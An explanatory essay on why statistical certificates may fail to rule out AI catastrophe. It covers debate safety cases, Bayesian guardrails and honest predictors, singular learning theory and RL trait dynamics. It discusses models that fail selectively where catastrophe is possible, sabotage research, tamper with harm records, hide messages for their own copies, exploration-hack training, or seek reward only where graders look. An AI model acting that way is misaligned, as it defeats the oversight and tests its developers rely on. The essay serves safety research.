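An aviation regulator knows what an accident looks like and in which conditions an aircraft will fly. Nobody can say as much about a general-purpose AI agent that writes software, runs experiments or manages a company's computers. A developer might still argue from a certificate. The agent errs in at most a small fraction of its decisions, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophic failure. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

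- The certifying sample covers the situations in which a catastrophe is possible.
- The loss counts a catastrophic action as an error.
- The error rate is small compared with the number of decisions the agent will make.
- The certificate still holds after the developer updates the model.
- Errors fall at random, so they are no more common where they would do the most harm.

### Situations too dangerous to sample

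*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. A developer cannot test an agent on a random sample of these, because a failure during the test would itself be a catastrophe. The tests have to use safe imitations, such as a simulated power grid. Real dangerous inputs then have zero probability under the distribution the tests are drawn from, so the bound does not cover them. Carlsmith's plan starts with an agent that follows instructions on safe inputs, and later steps have to extend that behaviour to dangerous inputs.

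Making a test more like deployment helps only if the agent cannot tell the two apart, and models are getting better at recognising tests. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes tests as spot checks. Bad behaviour in a test reveals a problem, but a dangerous system can also pass.

The loss function also has to count catastrophic behaviour as an error. A reviewer who assigns the loss may miss fabricated data in a paper if the agent that wrote it knows the field better. Harm can also build up from outputs that are each acceptable. If an agent slightly favours one supplier in each of a million purchases, no single purchase warrants a loss of 1, so the certified error rate can be zero.

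### Long deployments and changing models

Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe over N decisions. By the union bound, a failure rate of 0.01/N per decision is low enough. By the rule of three, certifying that rate takes 300N trials without a failure, so certifying one year of service would take 300 years' worth of traffic. An agent that makes only 100 high-stakes decisions needs 30,000 trials, which may be feasible in a simulator.

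Each update creates a new model that needs its own certificate, so a developer who releases 50 versions has to collect 50 separate samples and divide δ among the certificates. A theorem that bounded how much an update can change behaviour would reduce the sampling needed. AISI lists one such bound, on how fast a model forgets safety constraints during further training, as an open question and says it knows of no prior work on it.

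Updates can also make a model more capable, and a more capable model may do more damage with each error. An error rate that was tolerable in one version may therefore be too high in the next.

### Failures that a model can place

A generalization bound limits how often a model fails, but not on which inputs. The alignment team at UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining fraction ε of failures as scattered according to the data distribution. In the worst case for safety, a capable model controls which inputs it fails on. The bound holds in both cases, but it implies a low chance of catastrophe only if the failures are scattered.

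Suppose an agent makes a billion decisions, 1,000 of which offer an opportunity for catastrophe, and a certificate limits its failure rate to one in 10,000. If failures occur at random across decisions, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.1. But if the agent fails at every opportunity for catastrophe and nowhere else, it causes 1,000 catastrophes with an overall failure rate of one in a million, a hundredth of what the certificate allows.

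If a model fails on at most a fraction ε of decisions, and a fraction c of decisions are opportunities for catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe per decision is at most εc when failures occur at random. When the model fails selectively on those opportunities, the upper limit is the smaller of ε and c.

A developer who can convincingly imitate opportunities for catastrophic behaviour can test the model on them. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate at such opportunities is at most 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows ten catastrophes in 1,000 opportunities. Methods for estimating rare events could use fewer trials, but they need some clue about which situations cause failures.

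To choose where it fails, a model has to recognise the opportunities and behave differently when they arise. Research on evaluation awareness suggests that current models can already recognise many features of their situation, and the cryptographic backdoors show that different behaviour can go undetected by every efficient test of inputs and outputs. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces a model that does this deliberately.

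Search can also concentrate failures without any such intent. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 harmful plans that all score better than any safe one, and a safety checker wrongly approves each with probability 0.1%. If the checker's errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one. The planner will then choose a harmful plan, even though the checker's error rate on a random harmful plan is only 0.1%.

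One defence is to reduce the model's choice of output. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything. It also proposes research on "unexploitable search". An open-ended request, such as one for a computer program, has a huge number of acceptable answers, and a model could pick one that leaves a security hole or hides a message for another copy of itself. Unexploitable search is meant to prevent this by forcing a suitably random choice among the acceptable answers.

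Another defence is to design the procedure to withstand errors where they do the most harm. A reader of the agenda doubted whether anyone could separate systematic human errors from other kinds. The team replied that a debate protocol could instead assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and report uncertainty whenever that many errors could reverse the answer. For example, suppose 101 human judgements settle a question by majority, and up to five of them may be wrong. The protocol would accept a vote of 70 to 31, but it would report uncertainty on a vote of 53 to 48 because five errors could have changed the result.

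### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages research by faking results.

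The developers train the agent through debate, because people may be unable to judge its work directly. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a prover breaks an answer into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. The debate follows one branch of the argument until it reaches a claim simple enough for a simulated human judge. The safety case then makes four claims:

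1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with another strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The third claim relies on the low-stakes argument from the section on regret. If one decision can cost at most ρ and retraining takes effect after k decisions, the total loss over T decisions is of the order of

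ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term is there because debate rewards the wrong answer in some cases. Per decision, the first term shrinks as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. A run then contains ten errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in 4 million. But an agent that can choose when to make errors might make none in two runs out of three and 30 in the third, with the same average error rate. By Markov's inequality, it could not sabotage more than one run in three. Lowering this worst case to one run in a million would take an error rate of three in a billion.

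Buhl and colleagues propose several safeguards against such coordination. Resetting the datacentre prevents the agent from carrying plans from one run to the next, and frequent retraining penalises any errors that the debates detect. The company uses a paper only if it survives several separate debates. Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

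The first two claims also have gaps. A debater might avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it (exploration hacking), and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. A dishonest debater might also win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The prover-estimator protocol is designed to make such arguments lose, but it works only where small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer.

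Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be in high-stakes settings, where the third and fourth claims fail. They argue for continuing the work because an early system under tight restrictions could be low-stakes and still do the alignment research that later systems need. They also think that a theorem limiting the error rate would be substantial evidence that a model is not egregiously misaligned, but this is a judgement about which kinds of model are likely, which the theorem does not prove.

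*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in the industries that invented them. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system. Buhl and colleagues do start from a list of hazards (false papers, malicious code and the agent's escape), but they work out the argument only for false papers.

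### Bounding the risk of each action

A guardrail could estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it, instead of certifying an average risk in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on this risk. The guardrail keeps a list of theories of how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. It then calculates how much harm the most pessimistic plausible theory predicts.

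To define "plausible", rank the theories by their current probability. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory,

for every action at every time. The observations need not be independent. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's probability does not rise on average as evidence arrives. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value, and above that level the theory counts as plausible.

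Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and predict a 0.001%, 20% and 90% chance of harm, respectively. With α = 0.01, the last theory is excluded and the bound is 20%. The average over all three theories is about 2%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the bound.

The true theory has to be on the list, and its prior limits how small the plausible set can be. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the true theory needs a prior above 20%. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^(−1000), α must be below about 5 × 10^(−303). Even then, a rival with the same prior that predicts each observation slightly worse, by 0.01 nats on average, drops out after about 70,000 observations. But observations can't rule out a rival that differs from the true theory only about an action nobody has tried. If such a rival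 predicts that the action would be disastrous, the guardrail blocks the action, and with enough such rivals it could block almost every action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten slot-machine arms, in which any reward above a threshold causes an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. Between these extremes, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. Even if the risk of each action is limited to 10%, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions can reach 93%.

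Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" agree as long as the records are accurate, so observations cannot distinguish them until the records become inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues note that both theories remain plausible with high probability if α is small enough, so a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

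The calculations were exact in the game, but a real guardrail would have to approximate them with a neural network. An agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio replies that the approximation can improve with more computing power alone, without more data. This could tighten the safety bound, although more computing power usually makes AI more dangerous.

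### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's work on delegating risky decisions to an adviser, covered in the section on regret, is part of a broader programme she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She aims to define mathematically what it means for an agent to learn, plan and pursue a person's goals, and then to prove regret bounds for agents that do so. She argues that theory should come first because observing today's systems is not enough to show how systems with far greater capabilities will behave.

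Part of the programme tries to weaken the assumption that the true theory is on the list. No list that fits in a computer can contain a complete description of a world that includes the computer. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can describe part of the world, for example by specifying that every second coin toss lands heads, and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. A guarantee then needs some hypothesis to be right about the part it describes, which is a much weaker requirement than having the true theory on the list.

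These agents are still far from anything a company could train. AISI asks for guarantees that apply to agents on real hardware rather than to idealised ones such as Solomonoff inductors, which consider every possible computer program and which no computer can run exactly. It poses the problem of finding a set of hypotheses, with a preference for simple ones, for which a computer could calculate the best plan and the regret in a reasonable time. Even with a solution, someone would still have to show that a trained neural network behaves like the agent in the theorem.

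### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's later work tries to remove any reason for the model to choose its failures. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates how probable statements are. Its training data record most text as a claim by some source, so it learns that a blogger called a drug safe, not that the drug is safe. No training signal may depend on what happens after people use a prediction. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

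A predictor could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm in many related cases. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

We can define C and R by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C × R, so the overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is also at most C × R.

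Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the size of R depends on how the errors are related. This is another form of the premise about random failures. If one predictor in a million underrates this kind of harm in general, R is at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm requires.

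The value of C is also uncertain. Accurate predictors are extremely rare at initialization, so the biases of the training process largely determine which ones it finds. Bengio and colleagues reply that training without a signal about consequences does not directly favour dangerous predictors, and that any concentration on them would have to be accidental. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

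The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian answer, so the deployed system becomes safe if a system that gave the ideal answers would be safe. This result does not cover predictors that are still some way from the ideal.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, calls the framework a "fundamental shift" in developing safe AI. According to the paper itself, the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting. The guarantee also compares the system with the ideal Bayesian answer instead of the truth, so even a perfect predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain too little evidence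 of it.

### Theories that predict instead of certify

Other researchers want a theory that forecasts what training will produce. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. For an idealised Bayesian learner with a large number n of examples, it predicts the size of the generalization error instead of only bounding it. Under suitable conditions, the average error from learning is about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. This coefficient is lower for solutions that occupy a larger share of the nearby parameter settings.

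The theory also predicts abrupt changes. Between two kinds of solution, the learner approximately prefers the one with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 50, and a complicated one has λ = 100 but a loss lower by 0.001 per example. The learner chooses the simple solution up to about 670,000 examples and then switches to the complicated one. A test at 500,000 examples would reveal nothing about the second solution, but a developer who knew the coefficients could predict the switch. Jesse Hoogland and others hope to use the theory to understand how such structure forms in real networks.

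The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has argued that singular learning theory does not explain why networks generalize. The learning coefficient depends on how parameters translate into behaviour, and the theory does not show that behaviour with a low coefficient works well in the real world. Someone could design a model in which a useless rule has the lowest coefficient. Skalse also objects that the theorems describe Bayesian learners with unlimited data, while developers use gradient descent on finite data. Proponents can reply that they measure the coefficient in real networks, and that it may help to detect changes during training even if it does not explain generalization. UK AISI finds the theory attractive because standard convergence guarantees require convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

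A newer approach studies which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures behind such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, on small language models. In its simplest form, the equation says that

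change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each round scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, flattery rises to 11.8% after one round and about 81% after twenty, although nobody rewarded flattery itself. If no answer flatters the user, the covariance between flattery and reward is zero and flattery cannot spread.

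A model that seeks reward for its own sake has a reason to behave well only where its grader can see, so it may choose to fail where the grader can't. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours such reward-seeking. If training covers 100 environments equally, a habit that helps in only one is reinforced in 1% of episodes, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them.

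Evidence on whether further training makes models favour their grader is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of training what their grader and another authority each wanted, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This suggests that the effect depends on details of training that a useful theory would have to include, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result.

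A developer could use an accurate forecast to change training before a dangerous trait spreads, but the forecast would not guarantee safety, because it covers only traits that someone has thought to measure.

### The dispute over what theory can deliver

Some sceptics argue that sampling cannot establish worst-case behaviour. If a catastrophe depends on a situation that arises once in a trillion decisions, no feasible random test will include it. Bengio largely accepts this, which is why his guardrail evaluates each action as it arises.

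Others object that when a theorem does cover catastrophic behaviour, the guarantee comes entirely from its assumptions. The C × R bound follows in a few lines of algebra from assuming that C and R are both small, but nobody can calculate either. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence blank for two of the claims, including that small disturbances will not change the answers.

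UK AISI argues for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. The team sees these as a middle ground between experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about more capable ones, and full formal verification, which may be too hard. Stating the assumptions also lets other researchers challenge them one at a time. For example, experiments with human debaters exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists then redesigned the debate protocol.

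That process takes time, and there may not be much left. Interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt that Bengio's design would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems are advancing so quickly. Bengio responds that developers could build it iteratively at no greater cost, and that the same predictor could drive a capable agent without losing its guarantees. UK AISI says that the field is far from safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees.

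Buhl and colleagues hope to combine several imperfect arguments based on theory, behavioural tests and the model's internals. The combination helps much less if a single problem, such as a model that deceives its evaluators, would defeat every argument, just as combining copies of a model helps less when they share a flaw. Evidence from the model's internals would therefore add most if it remained reliable when the model was trying to deceive.
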